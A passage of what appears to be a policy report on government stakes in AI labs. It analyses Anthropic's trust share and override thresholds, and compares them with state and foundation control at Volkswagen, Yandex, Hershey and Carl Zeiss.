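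The current size of the supermajority is hard to establish. A threshold of 85% has been reported, and the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found voting thresholds for changing the trust in an older version of that document. But in the September 2026 version, loops found no such override, only a clause for converting Class T into ordinary shares. That conversion needed the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. loops infers that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

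If the threshold is still 85%, its effect depends on which votes count. If the Class F share counts, the founders start with 50.1% and need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%, while the other stockholders have at most 49.9% without them. If only Class A counts, holders of slightly more than 15% can block an override. The founders own about 13% of all shares and a larger fraction of the voting ones, so they are close to 15% and may be above it. Either way, investors would struggle to overrule the trust if the founders wanted to keep it.

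Zvi's reading, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, does not fit well with a simple threshold of 85% of all votes, because employees are unlikely to own 70% of Class A. It would make more sense if the Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to employees, had a separate vote on changes to the trust. The cover of Anthropic's filing says only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". The lawyers described the failsafe as a protection for stockholders in general. If Zvi is right, it would now let the people who run and staff the company remove the body that supervises them, perhaps without any outside investor agreeing.

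The employees' role might be a safeguard, because many people join Anthropic out of concern for its mission and could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the nonprofit's board and threatened to resign. Anthropic's staff might also side with Amodei in a similar fight with the trust, and they could have a formal vote as well as the threat to resign.

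The documents that would settle these questions were still private in early October. They include the trust agreement, an investors' rights agreement, and a voting agreement. The trust seems to be a party to the voting agreement, which could restrict whom it may elect. loops thought Anthropic might publish the trust and voting agreements as part of the listing. Anyone drafting a government share should check the exhibits to the final registration statement for these documents and ask Anthropic for any that are missing. Without them, a drafter could design a veto to work alongside the trust without knowing whether the founders and employees could abolish the trust a year later.

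Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on any change to the certificate of incorporation that would worsen that class's special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such a change unless it had already agreed to accept one.

### If someone else held Class T

Anthropic has also made plans in case the Class T share ends up with a holder who is not bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's account of the filing. Anthropic says this kind of planning is meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

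The directors' duty to consider the public benefit would be fairly thin protection if the trust's share passed to a new holder. That holder would presumably take over the trust's right to appoint directors and could elect people who care much less about safety. Large stockholders could sue those directors for ignoring the public benefit completely, but probably not for giving it very little weight. Most of the trust's value to the mission comes from the people who control the share, and the directors' duty cannot replace them.

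A government that acquired the Class T share would get the trust's influence over the board without the trustees' duty to serve the trust's purpose. It would not get a veto over named decisions, because the share does not carry one.

### Who can block what

The table below covers the same decisions as the OpenAI table. It uses "may" or "probably" where the final certificate or the private agreements could change the answer.

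| Decision | Who decides | What the trust can do | What the founders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | The company's management, under its board | No known veto; it can replace three directors | They hold the top two management jobs and can elect three directors |
| Sale of the company | The board, then a stockholder vote | It probably gets advance notice; its three directors need a fourth vote to stop the sale | They can defeat the sale in the stockholder vote if at least four of the seven agree |
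| New shares | The board, up to the number the certificate allows | No known veto; it can replace three directors | They can refuse to raise that number; new shares do not dilute Class F |
| Change to the certificate | The board, usually followed by a stockholder vote | It can probably refuse changes that harm Class T, unless stockholders use the override | They can defeat most changes; together with employees, they may be able to overrule the trust |
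| Removal of the CEO | The board | It elects three directors and nominates the seventh, but cannot dismiss him directly | They can elect three directors and will probably control the committee that must accept the seventh |

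## Volkswagen: a state's blocking stake beside a controlling family

A government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would share power with another, already powerful holder. Volkswagen has had this arrangement for decades. Lower Saxony, the German state where the carmaker has its headquarters, holds 20% of the votes. The Porsche and Piëch families hold just over half through the listed company Porsche SE.

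Lower Saxony owns ordinary shares in Volkswagen rather than a special share. At a share price of about €98, its stake is worth nearly €6 billion. A 1960 statute, the Volkswagen Law, gave the state more power than the same stake would carry under ordinary German company law.

### The 1960 law

The Nazi government founded Volkswagen in 1937 and paid for much of its factory with money confiscated from trade unions, so workers and unions had some claim on the company after the war. According to Hamilton's *European Court of Justice Rejects European Commission Action against Germany* (2013), they gave up this claim in 1960 in return for protection against any large shareholder taking control. Lower Saxony's government also presents the VW law as a balance of interests that recognises what workers and unions contributed (Niedersächsische Staatskanzlei, *Informationen zum EuGH-Urteil zum VW Gesetz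 am 22. Oktober 2013*, 2013).

The federal government and Lower Saxony each kept 20% of the shares and sold the rest to the public. Four rules in the law matter here:

- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
- Shareholder resolutions that need a three-quarters majority at other German companies needed more than four-fifths at Volkswagen.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as they owned shares.
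- Building or moving a plant needed the consent of two-thirds of the supervisory board.

Large German companies have two boards. A management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the managers and approves the biggest decisions. At companies of Volkswagen's size, a separate law lets employees elect half of the supervisory board.

The voting cap was the most drastic of the four rules. An investor with 60% of the shares would have had no more votes in an election of directors than Lower Saxony had with 20%. The federal government sold its shares in 1988, leaving Lower Saxony as the only public shareholder with these rights.

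### What the EU court struck down, and what survived

The European Commission sued Germany in 2005, arguing that the law breached the free movement of capital, an EU principle that limits how far governments can discourage investors from other member states. The European Court of Justice agreed in October 2007. Its finding, summarised in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-112/05* (2007), covered the voting cap, the 20% blocking minority and the two governments' right to appoint board members.

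The court objected mainly that these rules gave public authorities more influence than their investment would have given them under ordinary company law. Germany replied that the law protected workers and small shareholders. The judges accepted that those could be good aims, but did not see why they required a privileged position for the state. The rule on building and moving plants was not part of the case.

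The German federal government then introduced a bill in September 2008, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2008). The resulting amendment removed the voting cap and the board seats but kept the 80% rule. Germany argued that the court had objected to the cap and the 80% rule in combination, so repealing one of them was enough.

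The Commission thought each rule was unlawful and asked the court for fines, which Courthouse News put at $82 million. In October 2013 the court sided with Germany and dismissed the case (C-95/12). The judges decided only that Germany had done what the 2007 judgment required. They did not decide whether an 80% rule would be lawful if a government introduced one on its own today. *Germany will uphold the veto over Volkswagen's strategic decisions* (Ciechanowicz, 2013) overstates the ruling by presenting it as a general approval of the veto.

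By then, Volkswagen's shareholders had also written the state's rights into the company's basic rules, its articles of association. According to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, the articles let Lower Saxony appoint two supervisory board members as long as it holds at least 15% of the ordinary shares. They also contain the 80% rule, so it would remain if parliament repealed the law. The Commission complained about the articles too, but the court held that its 2007 judgment had dealt only with the statute.

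So the other shareholders agreed to give Lower Saxony back the veto it had lost as a legal privilege. The state can also block the removal of this veto, because changing the articles takes more than 80% of the capital represented at a meeting.

### What a 20% stake can block

At the end of 2025, Porsche SE had 53.3% of the votes, Lower Saxony 20.0% and Qatar's investment company 17.0%, according to Volkswagen. Other shareholders had the remaining 9.7%. Volkswagen has many preferred shares, which normally carry no votes, so the state holds 20% of the votes with only about 12% of all shares.

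Suppose only Porsche SE, Qatar and the state attend a general meeting, and the first two want to change the articles. The three hold 90.3% of all votes. Porsche SE and Qatar hold 70.3%, which is 77.9% of the votes at the meeting. That would be enough under Germany's usual 75% rule but not under Volkswagen's 80% rule, so the state can block the change.

Even if every other shareholder voted against the state, they would have only 80.0% of the votes, and the rule requires more than four-fifths. But if the state sold even a few percent of its shares, its veto would depend on small shareholders not voting.

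Volkswagen's supervisory board has 20 members when every seat is full. Employees elect ten, shareholders elect eight, and two come from Lower Saxony. Porsche SE can decide the eight shareholder elections with its majority. If a vote is tied, the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a casting vote.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the articles, or another decision that needs a special majority of shareholders | More than 80% of the capital represented | Lower Saxony alone |
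| Electing the eight shareholder members of the board | A simple majority of votes | Porsche SE alone |
| Building or moving a plant | 14 of the 20 board members | The employees' members alone; Lower Saxony only with five others |
| Another plan that needs the board's consent | A majority, with the chair breaking ties | The employees' members and Lower Saxony together |

At other German companies with the same kind of board, the shareholders can use the chair's casting vote to break a ten-to-ten tie in their favor, but at Volkswagen they can do this only if both of the state's members vote with them. The employees' members do not need the state's support to use the two-thirds rule for plants.

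The law mentions building and moving plants, but not closing them. TimesLIVE's *Planned job cuts* (2026) describes it as covering closures, and a company that closes a plant and makes the same cars elsewhere has arguably moved production. Whether the law covers closures rarely matters in practice, because employees and the state can together refuse consent by a simple majority.

### Porsche's attempt to take full control

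Porsche, then a much smaller sports-car maker, began buying Volkswagen shares in 2005. It held 30.9% when the court gave its first judgment in 2007, according to *Volkswagen Act*. Agence Europe's *Court agrees with Commission that Volkswagen Law infringes EU law* (2007) named Porsche among those who stood to gain. Without the cap, Porsche could use all its votes.

With half the votes, Porsche could choose the shareholders' members of Volkswagen's supervisory board, but it also wanted to give orders to the company's managers and take its cash. For that it needed a domination agreement, a contract that lets a parent company give binding instructions to a subsidiary. Companies usually combine it with a transfer of the subsidiary's profits. Shareholders must approve a domination agreement, by three-quarters at most German companies and by more than four-fifths at Volkswagen.

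At Volkswagen's annual meeting in April 2008, Porsche proposed deleting the 80% rule from the articles. The proposal needed an 80% majority, and Lower Saxony voted it down. Parliament amended the Volkswagen Law later that year but also kept the rule in the statute.

Porsche kept buying anyway. In October 2008 it disclosed that it held 42.6% of the voting shares and had options tied to another 31.5%, for a total of 74.1%. It said it aimed to reach 75% the following year. Since Lower Saxony held about 20%, very few shares were left for others to buy. Investors who had bet against the stock had to buy shares at almost any price, and the stock briefly rose above €1,000.

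Porsche's stake reached 50.76% on 5 January 2009, as recorded in Volkswagen's *Notices and disclosure of changes regarding the ownership of voting rights*. But Porsche had borrowed around €10 billion, and the financial crisis had made banks reluctant to renew its loans. Volkswagen had plenty of cash, but Porsche could not use it without a domination agreement. Even if every other shareholder had sold to Porsche, Lower Saxony's 20.2% would have left it with 79.8%, just short of what the agreement required.

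Porsche gave up trying to take over Volkswagen during 2009. Qatar took over most of Porsche's options and became a Volkswagen shareholder with 17% of the votes. Volkswagen then bought Porsche's carmaking business in two stages, finishing in 2012, and Porsche became one of its brands.

Lower Saxony won this conflict through its veto. Employees also opposed the takeover, but their seats on the supervisory board gave them no vote at a general meeting. How much the veto mattered compared with Porsche's debt is less clear. Porsche might have run out of money even under the 75% rule that applies to ordinary German companies, because exercising its options would have cost it billions more during a banking crisis. But 75% was within reach, while 80% was impossible without the state's agreement, so the takeover might have succeeded at an ordinary company.

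The state's veto stopped Porsche from taking full control, but the families who owned Porsche still ended up with most of Volkswagen's votes.

### Plant closures, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Volkswagen threatened to close plants in Germany for the first time in its history and cancelled a long-standing job guarantee. Sales had fallen in China and Europe, and its German costs were high. Employees held warning strikes. In December the company and the unions agreed to cut up to 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030, with no compulsory redundancies in that period. The deal avoided immediate closures, though Volkswagen stopped making cars at its small Dresden plant a year later.

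The state's 80% veto had little to do with this, because shareholders do not normally vote on closing a plant. Lower Saxony's two board votes mattered more, since management would have struggled to get a closure approved if the state had voted with the employees. But the agreement came out of wage negotiations, in which the unions could threaten to strike and the state was not a party.

The truce did not last. In 2025 new American tariffs added costs that Volkswagen estimated at nearly $6 billion a year, and the company fell to third place in China. By June 2026, managers were working on a plan that could double the job cuts already planned across the group to about 100,000, close four German plants, and move the passenger-car and components divisions into separate legal entities. Olaf Lies, the premier of Lower Saxony, who has held one of the state's board seats since May 2025, said the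 state would not agree to any plan that relied on plant closures.

The supervisory board rejected the plan in July. Hindustan Times' *Volkswagen Fights Chinese Competition—and Its Own Board—in Battle to Survive* reports, citing a person familiar with the vote, that the ten employee members and the state's two members voted against it and seven voted in favour. cash.ch's *Bericht* reports that Volkswagen did not comment on how individual members voted, and that one of the shareholders' seats was empty.

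The alliance defeated the plan in July, but an empty seat made the state's votes unnecessary. If Lower Saxony had changed sides, the plan would still have failed, with nine votes against the employees' ten. With every seat full, the same switch would have produced a ten-to-ten tie, and the chair could have approved the plan. The state's support is therefore usually decisive on such questions.

Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, then considered bypassing the board, according to Hindustan Times. TimesLIVE reported that the dispute could lead to an extraordinary general meeting. German company law lets managers ask shareholders to approve something the supervisory board has refused. Approval requires three-quarters of the votes cast, and a company's articles cannot raise that threshold.

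On the attendance figures above, Porsche SE and Qatar would have had 77.9%. The Volkswagen Law's 80% rule might not have stopped them, because it applies to resolutions that need a majority of the *capital represented*, and this one needs a majority of the *votes cast*. It also seems unclear whether shareholders can override the special two-thirds rule for plants. Nobody tested either question in 2026, but the state's alliance could win on the board and then lose at a shareholder meeting where the state thought it had a veto. *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that the state government had publicly warned the company against undermining the Volkswagen Law.

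The two sides unexpectedly reached an agreement the night before the board's next meeting, on 4 September. It allowed about 50,000 job cuts on top of those already planned. Lies said the board had agreed not to close any plants and that the Volkswagen brand would stay inside the parent company. In his view, this protected the state's influence, according to cash.ch's *Niedersachsens Regierungschef*.

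He had good reason to care about the legal structure, because Lower Saxony's board seats and its 80% veto exist at the parent company. If the plants had belonged to a subsidiary with its own board, the state would have needed new rights there. Transferring such central divisions would probably have required a special majority of shareholders, so the state could have vetoed it. After the agreement, the state repeated that it would block any separation of three core divisions (Vimal, 2026, *German state Lower Saxony opposes Volkswagen division spin-off plan*).

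The alliance with employees therefore protected the plants, while the state's veto helped to protect the structure that gives the state a say over them. How well the alliance protected the plants is debatable. Volkswagen has said that Hannover, Emden, Zwickau and Neckarsulm have no secured work after their current models end in the early 2030s. Unions expect managers to find solutions for all four, but the agreement does not seem to guarantee that they will.

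The labour peace again ended quickly when, at the end of September, Volkswagen terminated ten collective agreements in whole or in part, covering almost all the terms of its own wage deal. The unions say that deal applies to more than 120,000 employees. The guarantee against compulsory redundancies stayed in force. Talks began on 24 November and were due to continue on 15 December. *Volkswagen Aktie* (2026) warned that strikes could begin in January 2027.

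Lies attacked the terminations but apparently had no vote that could stop them. He also demanded that Volkswagen resume Gamechanger, a project to build a new production line for the electric Golf in Wolfsburg, which managers had stopped to save money. It "must come", he said, according to ecomento's *Lies macht Druck auf Volkswagen-Führung* (2026). A veto can keep a plant formally open, but it cannot make the company build a new model there.

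### The Volkswagen Foundation

The federal government and Lower Saxony created the Volkswagen Foundation in 1961 to fund scientific research, using money from the company's 1960 privatization. The foundation has its own investments. It is also entitled to the dividends on about half of Lower Saxony's Volkswagen shares, and it spends those dividends on research in the state. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it does not choose the company's directors or vote on its decisions.

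The ownership data fit this split. *Volkswagen AG (VOWG)*, an investor-data page, lists a nonprofit research-funding company in Lower Saxony with 6.03% of all Volkswagen shares and the state itself with 5.75%. Together they hold about 59 million shares, or 20% of the votes, so Lower Saxony seems to hold its voting stake partly through this company. The company's stake is about 30 million shares, so a dividend of €5 a share would bring in roughly €150 million for research.

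Income and control are thus held separately. If Volkswagen cut its dividend to keep a plant open, researchers would lose money, but the foundation could not vote against the cut. The state would make the decision and bear only part of the cost. The OpenAI Foundation has both income and control, while Anthropic's LTBT is nearly the opposite of the Volkswagen Foundation, with appointment rights but no dividends.

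### Has the state harmed the company?

Critics can point to the size of Volkswagen's workforce. The company employs many more people per car than its competitors do, and more than two in five of its employees work in Germany, according to Hindustan Times. Toyota has a smaller share of its workforce in Japan. Blume has complained of too many layers and duplicate structures, but when he tried to reduce them quickly, the state's and employees' representatives voted against it.

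A comparison with BMW and Mercedes-Benz also somewhat weakens the case for the state's blocking stake. Employees elect half of the supervisory board at both companies, but no German state has rights there comparable to Lower Saxony's at Volkswagen. Both companies built factories in the American South. Volkswagen's Audi brand never did, which left it more exposed to US tariffs. But Audi could have had many other reasons for its choice, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz are not a great comparison for Volkswagen because they mainly make luxury cars.

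However, Volkswagen became the world's second-largest carmaker under this ownership structure, and the alliance has not simply refused to let production leave Germany. The company has a factory in Tennessee, is building a $2 billion one in South Carolina for its Scout brand, and has invested billions of dollars in China. Building plants requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board, so the employees' representatives presumably supported at least some of this expansion.

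Several of Volkswagen's worst problems have no obvious connection to Lower Saxony's stake. Managers cheated on American emissions tests, the software subsidiary struggled, and Chinese rivals started a price war. The families who control Porsche SE have had more votes than Lower Saxony throughout Volkswagen's decline in China, so it would be strange to blame only the state.

I think the state has probably made Volkswagen's German operations more expensive and slower to shrink. The evidence that it caused the company's wider decline is much weaker. Some of the extra cost also pays for things Lower Saxony wants. In August 2026 its premier, Lies, said that more was at stake than returns or dividends, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Volkswagen* (2026). A premier whose voters work at a loss-making plant may see keeping it open as a success, even though it is a failure for Porsche SE's shareholders.

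### What carries over to an AI lab

The most useful lesson is that a government with few board seats can still decide a vote. Lower Saxony has only two of twenty seats, but the other eighteen are often split ten to eight. Something similar could happen at Anthropic if a government could appoint an eighth director. If the three directors whom the trust elects disagreed with the three whom the founders elect, either group could win over the seventh director and still have only four of the eight votes. The government's director would then decide whether the motion passed. At OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director, a single government seat would usually matter less.

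However, a board seat does not guarantee that its holder knows what the company is doing. Members of Lower Saxony's government sat on Volkswagen's supervisory board when the emissions cheating became public in 2015, and they had not prevented it. A government director at an AI lab might likewise learn about a dangerous model later than the employees who built it.

Volkswagen's employees elect half of the supervisory board, and without them the state could not have blocked the July plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have no real equivalent, because their staff do not elect directors. Staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but a government cannot rely on them to do so in support of its position. A special share at a lab would have to list the decisions that matter, because the government could not count on an allied bloc to help it block any others.

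Copying the 20% stake would also be expensive. At the valuations in the earlier sections, a fifth of OpenAI would cost about $250 billion and a fifth of Anthropic about $220 billion. A fifth of Anthropic's shares would carry less than a fifth of the votes, because ordinary shareholders together have at most 49.9%. The government could instead get a veto through a special share bought for a dollar. Lower Saxony lost its statutory board seats under EU law on the free movement of capital, but that law would not prevent Congress from creating a special share.

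But a cheap veto can be used for the same sort of bargaining. Lower Saxony can block a change to the articles for any reason, including to protect jobs in Emden. A federal government with an unrestricted veto over the sale of a lab could withhold consent until the company promised to build a data centre in a particular state, even if the sale raised no security problem.

The biggest difference is that the other holders at Volkswagen, the Porsche and Piëch families, want returns. They may dislike keeping an expensive plant open, but they can calculate what it costs them, and disputes at Volkswagen tend to end in a compromise over numbers, such as fewer jobs, later closures or a smaller saving. The families can accept a bad deal for the sake of peace because they lose only money. Other shareholders bear most of that loss, since Porsche SE owns only about 31% of all Volkswagen shares, according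 to *Volkswagen AG (VOWG)*.

A mission body such as Anthropic's trust differs from the families because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and must serve the trust's purpose. If the government wanted Anthropic to give the military a model that the trustees considered unsafe, a higher share price would not compensate them. The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because its shares give it a financial interest, as the families' shares do, but its directors are not supposed to sacrifice the mission for money.

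This could make agreement easier as well as harder. A government and a mission body might both want to delay a release that investors wanted soon, and the mission body could then play the role that employees play at Volkswagen. But if they disagreed about the company's purpose, they might have no compromise available. Volkswagen offers little evidence about that kind of dispute, whereas the Russian technology company Yandex and the German optics maker Zeiss each had a foundation with its own purpose.

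## Other companies where the state met a foundation, trust or founder

In three other companies, the state dealt with a foundation or trust that served a purpose rather than investors. The Russian government gained influence over Yandex, the country's largest search engine, through a formally independent foundation. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court against the charitable trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey. At the German optics maker Carl Zeiss, government ministers hold positions in the foundation that owns the company.

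### Yandex

Yandex had a Dutch parent company with shares on the Nasdaq, but most of its business was in Russia. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, held shares with ten votes each, which gave him nearly half the votes. The state-owned bank Sberbank held a golden share that let it stop any single investor from acquiring a 25% stake.

By 2019 this no longer satisfied the Russian authorities. A bill in parliament would have capped foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20%, a limit that a company listed in New York could hardly have met. Cordell (2019) reports that Volozh said Yandex had been discussing a new structure for more than a year, and describes the resulting structure as an attempt to settle ownership disputes with the government.

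In November 2019 Yandex announced that Sberbank's golden share would go to a new Public Interest Foundation. Sberbank gave it up for €1, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Sberbank accepts Yandex restructuring, to sell golden share for €1* (2019). The foundation had no claim on Yandex's profits, but its share carried more power than Sberbank's version. It could:

- stop any investor, or group of related investors, from building up a stake of 10% or more
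- block some deals over sensitive assets, such as important intellectual property and the personal data of Russian users
- put two representatives on Yandex's board

The foundation's threshold was lower than Sberbank's, so a foreign fund that owned 8% of Yandex could have bought another 5% without asking Sberbank, but it would have needed the foundation's consent.

The foundation's board had eleven members, all Russian citizens, according to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*. Three were Yandex executives, including Volozh, ITMO News reported. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advised Yandex, says the board would include people from major universities and nongovernmental institutions. But most of Russia's major universities are state-owned, and the government has a large say in who runs them. The government could therefore expect the board to consider its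 views sympathetically, even without appointing any officials to it.

The state also helped to shape Yandex's arrangement. *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share* (Aris, 2019) reports that the company had reached an agreement with the authorities, who feared that foreigners would take control of a strategically important company. In a statement reproduced by GuruFocus, Yandex's chairman said the changes balanced "the concerns of public authorities" with the interests of shareholders, employees and users.

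Yandex's shares rose 11% on the day of the announcement, according to InvestFuture's *Yandex. The worst is over*. Investors were relieved because they had feared something worse than a golden share, and Yandex also announced that it would buy back up to $300 million of its own shares. The rise therefore does not mean they thought a golden share was good for the company.

Volozh kept his votes, so he could still defeat most shareholder resolutions and strongly influence who sat on the board. But no one, including him, could sell a big stake to a foreign buyer if the foundation objected. There seems to be no public record of the foundation using its veto against him.

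Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the company far more than the golden share had. The European Union sanctioned Volozh that June, and the special voting shares that had protected him from other shareholders didn't help him. In December he told employees that he was leaving, that he had had to resign from all his positions that year, and that the board and managers were planning a restructuring (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Arkady Volozh, founder of Russia's tech giant Yandex, to leave company* (2022)).

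In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors that included its managers, for 475 billion roubles, or roughly $5 billion. Russian rules required sellers from countries the government considers unfriendly to accept a discount of at least half. The parent kept a few international businesses and renamed itself Nebius.

The foundation kept its role after the sale. The Dutch parent was to buy back and cancel the old golden share, while the foundation received a new one in the Russian holding company, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. A managers' fund received a second special share, which lets it veto certain board and shareholder decisions. The new Yandex therefore has two holders of special shares, as Anthropic does.

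The Russian state's power over anyone who wanted to leave, rather than the golden share, mainly decided how its dispute with Yandex's foreign owners ended. The discount rule let the owners sell, but for at most half of what the business was worth. A government that negotiates a narrow special share in a company keeps all its other powers over that company, and the holders of the other special shares have to take those powers into account.

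Yandex's foundation needed a new share because the Russian business now had a different holding company. Lower Saxony would likewise have needed new rights if Volkswagen had moved its plants into a subsidiary. A government with a veto at OpenAI or Anthropic would want its rights to still apply if the models and laboratories moved to another company.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909. In 1918 he gave the school's trust almost everything he owned, including his shares in the chocolate company. By 2002 the trust had 32% of the Hershey Company's shares but 77% of the votes, because it held a class of stock with extra votes.

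*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion, so a bad decade for the company could have seriously hurt the school. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office, which supervises charitable trusts, had reportedly urged the trustees in December 2001 to spread the risk.

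On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell Hershey. The state had no share in the company and no veto over a sale, and the trust document gave the trustees full authority over investments. But many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and organised protests. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, publicly opposed the sale.

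Fisher could not forbid the sale himself, so in August he asked the local court to require its approval for any deal, and then to block a sale while it considered the question. He argued that the public is the real beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not use a trust to harm the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its own purpose. Their trust's purpose was to run a school, and nothing in the trust document required them to protect jobs.

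Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls Fisher's argument novel and his handling of the case outrageous, though it accepts that a board member could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale. Fisher conceded that the trust had imprudently put too much of its money in one company, but said it did not need to fix this within days or weeks.

The judge temporarily blocked the sale on 4 September, reasoning that a buyer would probably cut jobs and that the trust had always earned more than the school spent. Legal experts told newspapers they expected the trustees to win on appeal.

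The trustees abandoned the sale before the appeals court ruled. On 17 September they considered a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, which promised to keep the local factories open. After ten hours they rejected it and all the other bids by ten votes to seven. The appeals court upheld the order the next day by four votes to one, though it considered only whether the judge had any reasonable grounds for it.

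Fisher stopped the sale 36 days after he first went to court, without proving that it would have been unlawful. Delay helped him because bidders will not wait indefinitely. Public anger also helped him. The chairman of the trustees had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home.

An attorney general without a veto may therefore still be able to stop a sale if a court is willing to delay it for a few weeks. California gets 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation consents to a change of control, which would give the state's attorney general time to seek a delay.

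In November Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees were leaving, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new trustees from central Pennsylvania joined the board.

Pennsylvania then wrote Fisher's position into law. The governor signed the statute on 6 November, the day after Fisher lost the election. It requires trustees of charitable trusts to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business they own. A trust that controls a listed company it received from its founder must also notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control.

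If the attorney general objects, the trustees have to justify the sale in court with "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. In 2002 the burden was on Fisher, who had to persuade a judge to stop the sale. The trustees must now show that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and to prevent a large loss to the trust, or to avoid damage to its charitable purpose. A sale that only made the school richer would probably fail this test.

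The trust still controlled the company in 2016, when Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez.

### What Hershey's share price can and cannot show

To find out what the attorney general's intervention had cost, Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price.

A share price can rise because the whole market rises, so they first worked out how Hershey's shares normally moved with the market. They used the S&P 500 index and the 100 trading days before the period in which a sale seemed possible. This gave them an equation for the return to expect on any given day:

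expected return = λ + φ × market return

Here λ is Hershey's expected return on a day when the market does not move, and φ measures how strongly its shares follow the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Klick and Sitkoff then compared each abnormal return with the usual daily variation in abnormal returns, a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points.

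| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return | Abnormal return in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The plan to sell becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% | 21.3 |
| 4 September | The court blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% | −3.9 |
| 18 September | The market reacts to the trustees giving up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% | −9.8 |

Chance alone would produce a difference of more than about two standard deviations on roughly one day in twenty, but it would almost never produce a difference of 21. The shares also recovered by an abnormal 3.0% on the day after the court's order, when the trustees appealed and newspapers reported that they would probably win.

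The result held up under several checks. Rival chocolate and food companies had no comparable jump in July or fall in September. Estimating the equation over other periods, or leaving out a six-week strike at Hershey that spring, made little difference to the result.

From these figures, Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust lost about $850 million of this, or 15% of its assets. Other shareholders, who had no say in the dispute, lost the remaining two-thirds.

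The study is very good evidence that investors expected the sale to make them money. It is weaker evidence for another of its conclusions, that the trustees had been supervising the company badly. Buyers usually pay well above the market price for control of even a well-run company, so the shares would probably have jumped anyway.

Klick and Sitkoff accept that they cannot tell whether investors expected better managers, savings from a merger, or a buyer who would pay too much. They argue that the trustees had passed up money in any of these cases. That seems right from the school's point of view, but society as a whole did not necessarily lose $2.7 billion. If Wrigley had overpaid, for example, Hershey's shareholders would have gained what Wrigley's shareholders lost.

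The share price also doesn't measure the harm the sale would have done to workers or the town. But shareholders' losses were very large compared with any plausible benefit to either. Fisher claimed in television advertisements that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs. Even if that was true, shareholders lost up to $450,000 for each job. In 2007 Hershey announced layoffs, plant closures and a new factory in Mexico anyway. The intervention was probably bad for the school and may not have helped the workers much.

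Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, economists could run the same kind of study if the government announced a special share in the company. A fall in the price would show roughly what investors expected to lose, for instance from takeover bids that would no longer come. It would not show whether the veto was worth having, because if the government stopped a hostile state from buying the company's best model, most of the benefit would go to people who own no Anthropic shares.

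### Carl Zeiss

The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It became the sole owner of the Zeiss company in 1891 and of the glassmaker Schott in 1919. Under Abbe's statute, a government department in Weimar ran the foundation from the beginning, serving as its Foundation Administration.

This worked as long as everyone agreed which government was the right one. In June 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany expropriated both companies in Jena. David's partisan account from the West German side, *The Carl Zeiss Foundation is Firmly Established*, says this happened on Russian orders and without compensation. The foundation set up a new legal seat in West Germany, where the managers of the two companies exercised the Administration's rights themselves. In 1959 they handed those rights to the education ministry of the state of Baden-Württemberg, according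 to an older edition of the foundation's statute.

East Germany did not accept any of this. It had abolished its own states in 1952, and a district council in Gera claimed to be the rightful Foundation Administration. The council sued in London in the foundation's name to stop the West German company's distributors from using the Zeiss name. Britain did not recognise the East German government, so English judges had to decide whether one of its organs could act for the foundation. In 1966 the House of Lords let the case go ahead. The two Zeiss companies settled in 1971.

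After German reunification, the eastern and western businesses largely came back together. Under the current statute (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024), the Foundation Administration is no longer one department but the two ministers responsible for universities in Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia. They hold their seats because of their office, so an election can replace them.

A 2004 reform greatly reduced the ministers' power over the companies. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Structure* explains that Zeiss and Schott had until then been legally part of the foundation, so a disaster at one could have endangered the other. The reform made them separate stock companies, each wholly owned by the foundation. Dieter Kurz, who ran Zeiss at the time, called the change crucial to the company's growth targets, according to *Carl Zeiss Restructures* (2004).

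A three-member Shareholder Council now votes the foundation's shares. The ministers appoint its members, but two business and science associations each propose one, and all three should have experience running or supervising international companies. The ministers can dismiss a member early only for an important reason. Before the Council votes at a company's general meeting, it must tell the ministers the agenda and let them comment, but does not have to follow their advice.

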